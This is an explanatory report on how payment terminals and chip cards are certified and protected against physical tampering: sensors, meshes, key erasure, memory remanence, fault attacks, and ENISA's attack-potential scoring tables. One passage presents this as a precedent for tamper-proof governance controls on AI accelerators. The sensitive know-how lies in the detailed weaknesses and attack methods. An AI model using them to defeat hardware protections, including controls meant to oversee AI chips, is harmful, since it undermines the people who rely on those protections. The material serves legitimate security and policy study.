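# Payment-card terminal and chip certification as a precedent for tamper-responsive AI hardware

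## What does payment hardware protect, and who certifies it?

A payment terminal is the device on a shop counter that reads a payment card and takes the customer's personal identification number (PIN). The card contains a secure chip, an integrated circuit that stores secret keys and computes with them. Terminals and cards follow EMV, a set of chip-card specifications named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. Both must protect their secrets even from people who can take them home and open them. The Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council approves terminals, and EMVCo evaluates card chips. These are industry bodies backed by the card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, not public authorities.

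### One purchase, four secrets

A customer inserts her card into a terminal to pay for €39 of groceries, about the average card payment in the euro area according to the European Central Bank, or ECB (2026). The terminal powers the chip through its metal contacts and reads the account data, including the card number and expiry date. An ordinary contact card sends this data unencrypted, and anyone who copies it at the terminal can try it at an online shop. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements, v6.1* (2022) therefore requires the terminal to encrypt account data on arrival or keep it inside a protected processor. PTS stands for PIN Transaction Security, and POI for point of interaction, the Council's term for a terminal.

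Next the card has to show that it is genuine. The terminal sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it with a private key that never leaves the card. EMVCo's *EMV® Security* explains that the terminal can check the signature without sharing any secret with the card, using only public keys that the card's bank and the network vouch for. The number changes with every purchase, so a recorded signature can't be reused. The private key has to stay secret because a thief who extracted it could build a copy of the card that a terminal working offline would accept.

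The customer now types her PIN. If her card uses an online PIN, the terminal encrypts the digits as soon as she presses enter and sends them to her bank. If it uses an offline PIN, the terminal passes the digits to the chip, which compares them with a stored copy. Inside the terminal, the digits may travel unencrypted only through a protected enclosure. When the keypad and card reader are in separate modules, the link between them must be encrypted. In 2025 EMVCo began withdrawing the unencrypted offline PIN at unattended machines, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

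The terminal encrypts PINs with its own keys. Anyone who extracts those keys can decrypt the PIN of every customer who uses that terminal afterwards, so they are more valuable to an attacker than any single PIN. The Council therefore sets a higher minimum attack potential (a points score for the effort an attack needs) for keys that protect PINs than for keys that protect account data.

The last step is the bank's decision. The chip computes a second code over the transaction, this time with a session key that only the card and the issuing bank can produce. The terminal sends this code, the amount, the account data and any online PIN to the acquiring bank, which handles the shop's card payments. The acquiring bank re-encrypts the PIN inside a hardware security module, a hardened computer for handling keys, and forwards everything through the card network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank's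 computer checks the code, the PIN and the balance, then approves or declines the transaction. A forger who has only the private key cannot pass this check, because it also requires the secret that the card shares with its bank.

In each case, the person holding the device doesn't own the secret inside it. The customer's PIN passes through the shop's terminal, and the customer's card holds the bank's keys. The Council therefore requires that recovering PIN digits from a terminal's sound, radio emissions or power consumption meet a minimum level of difficulty, even when the sales clerk is helping the attacker.

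### Resistance, evidence and response

Engineers divide the physical defences of such devices into three kinds. Tamper resistance makes intrusion slow or difficult, as the walls of a steel safe do. Tamper evidence makes an intrusion visible afterwards, like the button on a jam-jar lid that pops up once someone has opened the jar. It doesn't prevent intrusion, and it only helps if someone checks for it. Tamper response detects an intrusion and automatically triggers a defence. Some cash boxes spray ink over the banknotes when a robber forces the lid, and a payment terminal erases its keys when it detects tampering.

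A terminal combines tamper resistance, evidence and response, but relies most on response. Under version 6.1 of the Council's requirements, a terminal that detects physical penetration must stop working immediately and erase its sensitive data so that it cannot feasibly be recovered. The requirement lists drills, lasers, chemical solvents, opened covers, split casings and ventilation openings as ways in, and the list is explicitly not exhaustive. Evidence plays a smaller role. For example, the card slot must be in full view so that a customer has a chance of noticing wires running out of it. A bank card is in a weaker position than a terminal because it has no battery. Its chip can react to an attack only while it has external power, and otherwise depends on resistance.

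Version 7.0, the newest version of the requirements, slightly relaxes the rule that a device must erase its keys when it detects tampering. According to the Council's announcement, *Just Published* (Malone, 2025), certain keys may survive a tamper event if the design has forward secrecy, meaning a stolen key does not unlock earlier messages, and if an attacker could extract the key only by destroying the processor that uses it.

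The Council acknowledges in version 6.1 that enough time and effort will defeat virtually any physical barrier. Its stated aim is to make fraud less likely and limit the consequences, and it weighs that benefit against the cost of designing and manufacturing the protection.

### Who approves, and who enforces

To get a new terminal approved, a manufacturer sends samples and documents to a private evaluation laboratory recognised by the PCI Security Standards Council. The laboratory tests the terminal and writes a report. If the Council is satisfied after reviewing the report, it approves the model and adds it to a public list, according to its *PCI PIN Transaction Security Device Testing and Approval Program Guide, v1.9* (2020). Every January after that, the manufacturer must attest that it has not changed the firmware of its approved models beyond what the programme permits. If it does not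 attest, the Council stops processing its new submissions.

Chips go through a parallel process run by EMVCo, which the card networks created in 1999. EMVCo writes the security requirements and audits the laboratories but does no testing itself, according to EMVCo's *An Introduction to: EMVCo Approvals and Evaluations* (2025). Its security evaluations cover the bare chip and the platform, meaning the chip together with its operating system. A finished card needs both of these evaluations, as well as functional tests showing that it communicates and processes payments correctly. In 2024 EMVCo gained accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products.

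EMVCo also approves terminals, but only for function. It checks whether the electrical and radio interfaces work and whether the payment software follows the specification. The Council covers whether someone can open the terminal and steal its keys. A terminal maker therefore normally deals with both bodies. In its guide, the Council expects little or no overlap between its tests and EMVCo's interface tests.

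The Council's 2020 guide lists its members as American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa, and those five own EMVCo together with UnionPay. Neither body can compel anyone to buy an approved product. EMVCo states that it mandates nothing, though others may require conformance, and the Council leaves compliance, enforcement and adoption to the individual card networks.

A chain of contracts makes approval binding. A bank that wants to issue cards or serve merchants on a network must accept the network's rules, and the bank that serves merchants, called the acquiring bank, passes the relevant rules on in its agreement with each merchant. The manufacturer is responsible for a terminal until someone loads the first payment keys or the terminal reaches the place where it will first be deployed. After that, the networks' operating rules make the acquiring bank and its agents, including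 merchants, responsible for it.

Visa's contracts also let it charge the acquiring bank a penalty when one of the bank's merchants breaks the PCI Data Security Standard. That standard governs the systems that store and process card data. It is separate from terminal approval, though the security firm VikingCloud notes that people often confuse the two. The card networks' operating rules also determine which types of terminal a merchant may use. Mastercard's *Terminal and PIN Entry Security Standards* (2020), for example, addresses whether a terminal with an expired approval may still operate on its network. A merchant using an unapproved terminal is therefore generally in breach of a contract rather than a statute.

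This gives the networks strong leverage, because few shops can do without card payments. But the networks can also relax their deadlines when replacing hardware gets expensive. Visa announced in 2018 that it would stop accepting terminals approved under version 3 of the requirements, and the date was later pushed back, according to VikingCloud. More recently, version 5 approvals were extended by a year, to April 2027. *How PCI PTS v7 Will Impact Merchants and Payment Providers* (2026), from the terminal maker Ingenico, attributes that extension to the pandemic and supply-chain disruption, among other factors. A public regulator might well have done the same, but the companies that set these deadlines also answer to the banks and merchants who would pay to meet them.

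### Designs approved and devices in use

Certification applies to a design. A laboratory examines a few samples, and the approval covers every unit the manufacturer builds to the same hardware and firmware versions. Devices in the field therefore outnumber approved products by several orders of magnitude, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

EMVCo collects counts of cards from its six owners. Figures for terminals are less certain. Kavinsky, in *Cellular POS Terminals to Reach 247 Million by 2029* (POS means point of sale), reports estimates by the market researcher Berg Insight that 316.5 million terminals could take contactless payments in 2025 and that these were 92% of all terminals. That implies a total of about 344 million. Shipment figures come from *POS Terminal Manufacturer Shipments Worldwide* (2025), by the trade newsletter Nilson Report.

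| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Designs** | | |
| Card products with an EMVCo security evaluation | more than 900 | EMVCo |
| Mobile payment products with an EMVCo security evaluation | more than 190 | EMVCo |
| All products with an EMVCo approval or evaluation, functional tests included, end of 2025 | 11,627 | EMVCo |
| **Units** | | |
| EMV chip cards in circulation, end of 2024 | 14.7 billion | EMVCo |
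| Terminals in use worldwide, 2025 | about 344 million | derived from Kavinsky |
| PCI-validated terminals shipped in 2024 | 128.1 million | Nilson Report |
| Terminals in the euro area, end of 2025 | 25.7 million | ECB |

The figure of 11,627 includes every terminal interface and software package that passed a functional test, so most of it must be something other than security certification. EMVCo has issued far fewer security certificates, with a total of more than 2,300. There are more of these certificates than products, at least partly because EMVCo re-examines products before extending their certificates. It recognises 78 laboratories across all its tests, but only 14 for security evaluation.

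The evidence supports an estimate of several hundred million terminals worldwide, but nothing much more precise, because the available counts do not fit together well. If the world had 344 million terminals in 2025, shipments of 128 million in a single year would equal more than a third of them, which is a lot for machines that often stay in use for years. Either the number of terminals is growing and old ones are being replaced very fast or, more likely, the two sources define "terminal" differently. The ECB also notes that the euro-area figure includes some double counting, because in some countries a device that serves several acquiring banks is counted more than once.

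The figures for cards are firmer. The 14.7 billion chip cards made up 72% of all cards issued, up from the 13.7 billion chip cards reported a year earlier in EMVCo's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). In EMVCo's latest statistics, for 2025, 97% of in-person card payments worldwide were chip transactions. Dividing the cards in circulation by the roughly 900 evaluated card products gives about 16 million cards per product. This average is crude, because the 900 may include designs no longer on sale and some cards in circulation may never have gone through EMVCo, but it gives an idea of how many cards depend on one evaluation. If the laboratory misses a flaw in a popular design, millions of cards are issued with it.

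Approved devices also don't all meet the same standard. Ingenico estimates that an approval lasts roughly 10 to 12 years. The Council published version 7.0 in May 2025, with 59 changed requirements, and closed version 6 to new approvals at the end of June 2026. Terminals that already hold a version 6 approval keep it until April 2032. In 2026, approved terminals from three generations of the requirements may be in use at the same time.

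AI policy researchers are interested in this system because they face a similar problem. Some proposals for governing AI would build controls into AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that train and run AI models. A control might report a chip's location or stop it from working without a valid licence. The chip's owner must not be able to remove the control, even with the chip in its own building, its own engineers and as much time as it likes. Payment companies have spent decades trying to keep secrets inside hardware that other people hold, and they have had to decide how much protection is enough for each model of device.

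## How do terminals and cards resist being opened?

A payment terminal keeps its most important keys in a small memory that goes blank without power. A battery powers this memory when the terminal is unplugged. Sensors around the memory trigger erasure when someone breaks in, so the thief should get no keys. A card chip has no battery, so its designers have to make its secrets hard to reach even when no sensors are running.

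### From the case to the processor

The outermost sensor is usually a switch that the closed case holds down. Tierney (2018), in *Tamper proofing review*, took apart a £50 iZettle card reader held together by four screws, two of them under a label. When he removed the outer two screws, he felt a slight click as a button inside came up and set off the alarm. Because this kind of button senses the case rather than the screws, it still works if an intruder gets the case off with a screw in place.

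Larger terminals have several such switches. For *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson dismantled two models then common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. The Ingenico had one switch that opened when the two halves of the shell came apart, and four contacts under the top shell that raised the alarm if someone lifted the keypad panel. A conductive ring, powered by the battery, surrounded each contact. The researchers presumed the ring was there to stop an attacker from defeating the contact with a conductive liquid.

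A switch can detect a lifted lid but not a drill, so terminals use a mesh to detect drilling. A mesh is a long, thin conductor that runs back and forth across a surface, with gaps so narrow that a drill is likely to cut a line or push two lines together. In the Ingenico terminal, one whole layer of the circuit board was a mesh, which continued up a small wall that shielded the main switch. In the iZettle reader, a flexible printed mesh also covered the keypad, because attackers had got into earlier terminals through the front. Tierney adds that expensive devices use a different mesh pattern in every unit, so a map of one unit is useless for the next. The Dione terminal had nothing to detect drilling from the rear.

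Meshes vary in quality. Weingart (2000), in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, rates copper lines on a rigid board as cheap but only moderately secure, because their regular spacing makes them easy to find and reconnect. Lines of conductive paste on a flexible sheet are harder to find without breaking, and the sheet can wrap around the parts. Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020) describes a more elaborate mesh in IBM's 4758, a security module for bank computer rooms. That mesh had four overlapping patterns in a plastic sheet, which IBM set in a compound of similar chemistry so that an intruder would struggle even to detect the conductors. Anderson and his students attacked the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its hardware, although they found flaws in the banking software that ran on it.

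Potting is a hard, opaque resin, such as epoxy, that manufacturers pour over the sensitive circuits and let set. Anderson considers scraping it away a matter of patience, so potting mainly delays an attacker. It also provides poor evidence of tampering. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS POI Security Requirements Technical FAQs for use with Version 6* (2020) point out that the potted parts are inside the case, where nobody is likely to see them without opening it.

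These protections work only on the parts they cover. In *Attack Methods for HW devices with Security Boxes*, Ortega Chamorro (2013) listed design blunders for certifiers on behalf of the evaluation laboratory Epoche & Espri, including meshes that did not reach all the way round the device, switches in absurd places, and chips packed in modelling clay before the resin was poured. The two British terminals had a milder version of the same problem. Drimer and colleagues judged that both protected their stored keys fairly well, but in each, the wire carrying data between the card and the terminal ran outside the protected area.

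Other sensors monitor conditions inside the terminal, such as temperature and supply voltage. Deep cold lets memory keep its contents after the power is cut, and an abnormal supply voltage can make a processor misread its instructions or prevent erasure from working. Weingart therefore advises designers to determine the range of voltage and temperature within which every circuit behaves predictably. If the voltage drops as it does when the device is switched off normally, the device should halt, but if the temperature leaves the safe range, it should erase its keys. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's Requirement A3, changes in environmental or operating conditions must not compromise the terminal's security, but the requirement does not prescribe a method.

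The central component is a secure processor, which runs the cryptography and monitors the sensors. One example is the MAX32590, which Analog Devices sells for terminals and PIN pads. Its data sheet lists a temperature and voltage monitor, a shield over the silicon, connections for six external sensors and 24 kilobytes of battery-backed memory.

### From a broken line to an erased key

The MAX32590 drives each external sensor with its own random, changing pattern, which is harder to imitate than a steady voltage. If a drill cuts a line in the mesh, the pattern stops coming back, and if it presses two lines together, the wrong pattern comes back. The monitoring circuit runs on the battery, so it detects either fault even if the terminal has been unplugged for a week.

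The alarm then clears the key memory. In the MAX36025, a security chip from the same product line, the clearing function is wired directly to the memory, according to Maxim's *MAX36025* data sheet. It therefore does not have to wait for the main processor to start up and run a program. Passive erasure cuts the memory's power and lets the contents fade, while active erasure writes over them. Passive erasure can leave traces, and active erasure needs a reliable power supply, which an attacker may have cut. The design that Weingart describes cuts the power and simultaneously connects the memory's supply pin to ground to drain the remaining charge.

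A terminal has to erase only a small amount of data in response to a break-in. It may store many keys in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power and is hard to wipe. Anderson reports that in 2005 the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov recovered data from microcontroller flash memory that had been erased several times. Designers therefore encrypt the keys in flash under one master key, and keep that master key only in the battery-backed part of the secure processor. The MAX32590 has a dedicated 256-bit store for it. Erasing the master key makes the keys in flash unreadable. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PTS POI Evaluation FAQs* (2022) allow the encrypted keys to remain after a break-in, as long as the encryption meets the Council's rules on algorithms and key lengths.

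Volatile memory can retain data after it loses power. Below about −20 °C, static memory can keep its contents for several seconds, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, for minutes. Memory can also burn in, which means that cells that have stored the same value for a long time tend to return to it at power-up. Anderson describes a security module that had used the same master keys for some years. When it powered up, about 90% of the relevant bits took on their old values, which was enough to recover the keys. The usual defence against cold is a temperature sensor. Maxim's chip prevents burn-in by constantly inverting the stored bits, so that no cell holds the same value for long.

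Data retention time varies between memory chips, even within one product line. Anderson warns that a product can pass a retention test with one make of memory and fail it with the same make bought a year later. This is awkward for a system that approves a whole model after testing a few samples, because the memory's manufacturer may not know that anyone depends on how quickly it loses data.

The terminal maker WizarPOS tells customers in *Learning Tampered Events* that a terminal that detects tampering permanently deletes its payment keys, displays a warning and stays locked until they contact the company. Researchers at the University of Cambridge point out that a tampered terminal can no longer communicate with the bank but has no external mark that a customer could see. Erasure therefore protects the keys, but it does not protect a customer who types a PIN into the same plastic shell after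 a criminal has put different electronics inside.

### Dead batteries and false alarms

When a terminal's backup battery dies, its keys are lost, just as they would be in an attack. Terminals respond before that happens. Verifone's C680, a portable terminal, registers tampering as soon as its backup battery voltage leaves the range of 2.3 to 3.8 volts, according to Verifone's *C680 PCI PTS POI Security Policy* (2016). The lower limit makes sense because the sensors need power too. If the battery could still preserve the keys but not run the sensors, an intruder could open the terminal undetected.

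In Maxim's chip, the battery takes over only when the main power fails, so a terminal on a shop counter barely uses it, while an unplugged one in a stockroom depends on it entirely. Shops are not meant to replace the battery themselves. The manufacturer PAX tells merchants in *Why does my terminal say Attacked, Triggered, or PED Tampered?* that a damaged or worn-out internal battery produces the same message as an attack and that the terminal has to go in for repair.

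Temperature limits force a compromise between false alarms and missed attacks. The C680 registers tampering below −40 °C and above 100 °C, give or take five degrees. Verifone specifies storage between −20 °C and 70 °C, which leaves a good margin in a warehouse but not in an aircraft. Anderson notes that cargo holds can get as cold as −40 °C, and that his group has bought security modules on eBay that were dead when they arrived. A lower limit would save more shipments, but even the present one may leave a security gap. If the C680's memory behaves as Anderson describes, then between −20 °C and −40 °C it could retain data for several seconds after a power cut without the temperature sensor triggering. In that range the terminal has to rely on its other sensors and on fast erasure.

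More ordinary accidents can also trigger tamper detection. Bank of America's *SP30 PIN Pad* (2025) lists long drops, cracked shells, extreme heat or cold and the removal of any screw as triggers, and says that the merchant must then replace the unit. The payment processor Chase warns merchants that a hard jolt can flip the tamper switch inside a card reader. Eftpos Central, a supplier in New Zealand, says that many tamper events are accidental, but that a terminal can't distinguish an accident from an attack and so treats both as attacks. It gives no figures, so it is hard to say how many false alarms the industry tolerates. The industry can tolerate some because a false alarm costs a shop a replacement terminal and some lost sales, and the bank can load new keys into another terminal.

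Attackers could also use a terminal's reset function, so the Council's FAQs permit only one reset after a tamper event unless someone removes the terminal for inspection and repair. Before the terminal can take payments again, someone must be physically present and confirm that nobody has tampered with it. Two people must authorise this step, the terminal's records must show who did what and when, and each password must work only once and only on that terminal.

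Some owners trigger the tamper response on purpose. Verifone's policy describes dismantling a C680 terminal as a way to retire it, because this erases whatever data it still holds.

### What the Council requires

The rule on immediate shutdown and erasure is requirement A1 of version 6.1. Manufacturers have asked whether card readers and other devices that never handle a PIN could pass on tamper resistance and tamper evidence alone, if the attack scored enough points for difficulty. The Council said no. Every device needs tamper detection that is always active and erases its secret and private keys when someone breaks in, however strong its case is.

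The Council was less clear about how completely a tampered terminal must shut down. A manufacturer asked whether such a terminal could keep processing payments that need no PIN. The Council answered in its FAQs that the terminal must immediately stop all PIN payments, but did not directly address payments without a PIN.

Under version 6, a key need not be erased if something else disables the terminal and the key is hard enough to extract, or if the terminal never uses the key to encrypt data or authenticate anything. The surviving key also must not encrypt other keys, and a tampered terminal must not use it to download new ones, because the terminal could then return to service with a listening device inside. The terminal must take itself out of service, and an instruction in the merchant's manual to send it back is not sufficient.

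Version 7.0 adds the exception for designs with forward secrecy, in which a stolen key does not unlock earlier messages. One example is derived unique key per transaction, the method the C680 uses for PINs. The terminal encrypts each PIN with a new key, prepares later keys with a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse, and deletes each key after use. A thief who opens the terminal therefore cannot use the remaining keys to decrypt earlier PINs.

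Forward secrecy does not protect PINs entered after a thief extracts the key, because the thief can use it to calculate later keys. This is presumably why the exception, as Malone summarises it, also requires that extracting the key destroy the processor. A terminal with a destroyed processor can take no more PINs, and forward secrecy protects the earlier ones. The thief might still use the key to pass another device off as the terminal until the bank blocks it. For keys that qualify, the Council now accepts a processor that is hard to open in place of memory that erases the key when someone tampers with the terminal, which brings terminals slightly closer to the way cards work.

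### A chip without a battery

A bank card is unpowered nearly all the time. While it is unpowered, its chip cannot react if someone who has the card dissolves the resin around the chip, studies the silicon and cuts into it.

Card chips have a shield that resembles a microscopic version of a terminal's mesh. Anderson traces it to 1995, when the chip maker STM ran a zigzag sensor line across a chip's top metal layer. If the chip detects a break or short circuit when it powers up, it overwrites its keys, so an attacker tries to bypass or repair the shield before switching the chip on. Anderson considers an unpowered shield straightforward to attack with an ion-beam machine, which can cut and rebuild metal lines and rents for about $100 an hour. Chip makers have made this work slower. Some shields contain several lines that carry real signals, so an attacker has to repair any he cuts, and some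 chips have hard coatings that slow the machine's operator down.

A powered chip can do more, but it cannot rely on its power supply, because the attacker provides it. Attackers slowed the clock signal of early cards to read voltages from the chip's surface. Manufacturers responded with a circuit that resets the card when the clock runs too slowly. The clocks in cheap card readers were so erratic at start-up that they caused many false alarms, and cards eventually got their own clocks. A reset is a much milder response than a terminal's. It briefly delays an honest customer, whereas if the card erased its keys, the bank would have to pay for a new one.

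The attacker can also cut the card's power at any instant. If a card checked the PIN first and recorded a wrong guess afterwards, someone who cut the power between the two steps could keep guessing forever. A careful programmer therefore has the card deduct one attempt before checking the PIN, then restore it if the PIN is correct.

Chips can check or repeat their calculations to guard against errors that an attacker deliberately causes. With RSA, a widely used method for digital signatures, a single error at the right moment can produce a faulty signature from which an attacker can calculate the private key. Anderson advises programmers to check the result of every critical computation, and some chips do a calculation twice and compare the answers before releasing a result. Modern card chips also commonly encrypt their memory, so a probe on a memory line picks up scrambled data.

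The two schemes therefore certify different kinds of protection. Approval from the Council means that a terminal has a working alarm that erases its keys, whether or not the terminal is plugged in, and that the alarm is hard enough to defeat. An EMVCo evaluation means that the secrets in a chip are hard enough to extract, although the chip cannot respond to an attack for most of its life. A bare card chip would fail requirement A1 however hard it was to open, while a terminal that opens with a screwdriver can pass if it erases its keys by the time the case comes off.

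### Cost, size, heat and service life

The difference has more to do with engineering constraints than with how much anyone values the secrets.

| | Terminal | Card chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £50 for a basic reader (Tierney) | Low enough to replace cards cheaply after an attack (Anderson) |
| Size of the secure part | Processor package 15 mm × 15 mm (Analog Devices), plus mesh, resin and battery | A single piece of silicon, up to 25 mm² (Anderson) |
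| Temperature | Operates from −10 °C to 50 °C (Verifone) | No alarm unless powered |
| Service life | Version 6 approvals originally set to last just under ten years at most (Council's FAQs) | Until the card expires, usually within a few years |

Terminals have to be cheap enough for every shop, and Drimer and colleagues bought their two models online for under $20 each. The iZettle reader cost £50 and included a switch, a mesh and a secure processor. Much of the saving comes from putting the sensors' electronics on the same chip as the processor. Maxim claimed that its MAX32558 chip saved designers up to half the space on the circuit board, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Maxim's secure microcontroller delivers advanced cryptography, secure key storage and tamper detection* (2018). Card chips have less room to grow because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to break when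 the card bends.

Heat limits how tightly a designer can seal a device. Potting has to carry heat away from the circuits as well as keep intruders out, and any ventilation opening is also a way in. A terminal produces so little heat that it doesn't need a fan, so its maker can seal it completely. That may not be possible for AI accelerators, which need heavy cooling.

Repairs are a problem too, because opening the device erases it. By about 2000, according to Anderson, the better bank security modules had their batteries outside the sealed core, so an engineer could change them without touching the sensors. Verifone tells C680 owners that the terminal has no parts they can service and that they must never try to take it apart.

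A terminal's physical defences also date from the year it was designed. The manufacturer can update the firmware on a terminal already in use, but it cannot upgrade the mesh remotely. Ingenico argues that merchants should not treat an older approval as a security weakness, because current standards protect against current threats. However, Ingenico has an interest in that view because it sells terminals under older approvals, and a terminal near the end of a ten-year approval must resist newer attack tools with its original mesh and switches.

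## How is the cost of an attack turned into a pass mark?

Both certification schemes measure the difficulty of an attack in points and call the total its attack potential. An evaluation laboratory looks for the easiest way to reach a secret, then gives more points the more time, skill, inside information, sample devices and equipment the attack would take. The product passes if the easiest attack the laboratory can find scores at least the required minimum.

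### From dollars to points

The points have an economic basis. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for secure devices in financial services (ISO, 2017) treats an attack as "not feasible" if it would cost more than it could bring in, even if it is technically possible. The PCI Security Standards Council once applied this idea directly by stating its minimum attack costs in dollars. It later replaced the dollar amounts with points to match international standards and make the calculation more general, according to its rules for PIN entry devices, *Payment Card Industry PED Security Requirements* (2009).

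With points, the laboratory doesn't have to decide questions such as how much a month of a skilled engineer's time is worth in a particular country. But a score doesn't measure what the thief would gain, so the Council has to set a higher minimum for more valuable secrets.

The PCI Security Standards Council's own scoring table is in Appendix B of its Derived Test Requirements, the manual for testing each requirement. The public requirements give the minimum scores but refer to the manual for the calculation, so a reader cannot calculate a score from them alone. The Council's *PED DTR* page, which dates from the older rules, offers the manual only to people who accept a confidentiality agreement. Malone lists a version 7.0 manual in the Council's document library but does not reproduce the table.

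The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a comparable table in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (February 2025). A security box is an enclosure that protects the sensitive parts of a device, such as a payment terminal, a bank's hardware security module or the tachograph that records a lorry driver's hours. The document belongs to the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. It was not legally binding when published because the European Commission had not yet adopted it.

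### The six factors

ENISA's table has one column of points for identification, which means devising the attack and making it succeed once, and another for exploitation, which means repeating it on another unit.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Elapsed time** | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Up to a day | 1 | 2 |
| | Up to a week | 2 | 3 |
| | Up to a month | 3 | 4 |
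| | Over a month | 5 | 7 |
| **Expertise** | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient person | 1 | 1 |
| | Single expert | 2 | 3 |
| | Multiple expert | 5 | 6 |
| **Knowledge of the product** | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 3 | 4 |
| **Access to samples** (one unit) | Non-functional | 1 | 1 |
| | Functional | 2 | 2 |
| | Fully operational | 4 | 4 |
| **Equipment** | None | 0 | 0 |
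| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| **Window of opportunity** | Unlimited access | 0 | 0 |
| | Easy access | 1 | 1 |
| | Moderate access | 2 | 3 |
| | Difficult access | 4 | 5 |
| | No usable access | Not exploitable | Not exploitable |

The evaluator counts time in hours of labour, so a day is 8 hours, a week 40 and a month 180. If the attacker only has to wait, the evaluator divides the time by three, so resin that needs 24 hours to harden adds 8 hours.

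On the expertise scale, a proficient person knows how such products behave and how people usually attack them. An expert works with the relevant machines professionally and can devise new attacks. The highest level, multiple expert, applies only if different steps of the attack need experts in clearly separate fields, such as chemistry and microelectronics.

Restricted knowledge is information, such as a technical specification, that the manufacturer gives out on request while recording who receives it. Sensitive knowledge concerns the internal design, and an outsider might get it by deceiving an employee or by exhaustive reverse engineering. ENISA requires the evaluator to explain why an attacker could not replace the secret information with more time and skill, so that manufacturers don't gain points too easily through secrecy.

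The points for a sample device depend on how complete it is. A non-functional unit lets an attacker study the mechanical design. A functional one runs the final firmware but can't make real payments, while a fully operational one has live keys. If an attack needs several units, the evaluator multiplies the points by 1.5 for two, 2 for three or four, 4 for five to ten, and 5 for more than ten. ENISA expects most attacks on payment terminals to need one or two samples to develop and one to repeat.

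Standard equipment includes soldering irons, drills, syringes and dental mirrors. Computer-controlled milling machines, ordinary X-ray machines and digital oscilloscopes count as specialised, and a three-dimensional X-ray scanner counts as bespoke. A bespoke machine that anyone can rent may have to count as specialised.

The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the device at some risk of detection. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than an hour, moderate if less than a day, and difficult if a week or more. ENISA does not define a level for times between a day and a week, so the evaluator has to use judgement. If the attack takes longer than the secret stays useful, it is not exploitable. ENISA's example is a key that changes every week when the attack needs two weeks. An attacker who can work undisturbed, as the owner of an AI accelerator might, has an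 unlimited window, which is worth 0 points.

The evaluator scores the attack as a whole, not step by step, because otherwise a drill used in three steps would count three times. If different steps need different levels of skill or equipment, only the highest level normally counts. The attack must also reach something worth protecting, so getting past a tamper switch is not a complete attack if the attacker still can't get the keys.

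The total then falls into one of five bands:

| The product resists attackers whose attack potential is | Total points |
|---|---|
| High | 35 or more |
| Moderate | 25 to 34.5 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 16 to 24.5 |
| Basic | 14 to 15.5 |
| No rating | Up to 13.5 |

### Why there are two phases and one total

Identification ends with a script, a step-by-step description of the attack. The evaluator then assumes that a different person follows the script on another unit. That person doesn't have to discover where to drill or when to interfere with the power supply, so repeating the attack usually takes less time and skill. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021), an industry group's scoring method for login software, also separates identifying an attack from repeating it, and notes that identification generally takes most of the attacker's resources and skill.

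Evaluators of smartcards, the broader class of chip cards that includes bank cards, separate the phases, although the general Common Criteria method does not. According to ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), they do this because people who rely on a certificate need to know both the cost of the first attack and the cost once someone has published a script on the internet.

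In the same document, ENISA acknowledges that assuming full sharing of the script is a worst case. Criminals who attack cards for profit may not want to help rival gangs. The assumption still seems sensible for a mass-produced device, because a gang can use its own script on hundreds of terminals without sharing it, and academic researchers publish their methods.

ENISA adds the two scores because both phases together make up the complete attack. This was apparently unclear to some readers, since the revision history in Common Criteria (2013) shows that editors of the smartcard method added explicit statements about summing the points in December 2007.

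A single total can hide how an attack's cost is split between devising it and repeating it, and that split matters a great deal when millions of units are in use. If devising an attack costs I and each repetition costs E, attacking n units costs I + nE, or I/n + E per unit. As n grows, the cost per unit approaches E.

For example, working out an attack might cost €100,000 for one terminal model and €20,000 for another, with each unit attacked afterwards costing €500 for the first model and €5,000 for the second. Working out the attack and using it on one unit would then cost €100,500 for the first model and €25,000 for the second, so the first looks about four times as secure. If the thief attacks a thousand units, the average cost per unit is €600 for the first model and €5,020 for the second. The attack on the first model is close to a class break, which is an attack that, once found, works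 on every unit at little extra cost.

The total includes only one repetition, however many units there are. ENISA's table compensates slightly by giving most kinds of effort more points in exploitation. For example, more than a month of work gets 5 points in identification but 7 in exploitation. The PCI Security Standards Council goes further and sets a separate minimum for exploitation.

### How the smartcard table differs

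EMVCo requires card chips to reach the High band. On ENISA's smartcard table, High starts at 31 points, four fewer than for a security box. The smartcard and security-box tables give different points for the same attack effort, so the lower number does not mean a chip is easier to approve.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Elapsed time** | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
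| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (exceptional) | 6 | 10 |
| **Expertise** | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient person | 2 | 2 |
| | Single expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple expert | 7 | 6 |
| **Knowledge of the product** | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted (shared under a confidentiality agreement) | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive (separate teams only) | 4 | 3 |
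| | Critical (need-to-know teams only) | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ | 9 | Not practical |
| **Access to samples** | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| **Equipment** | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
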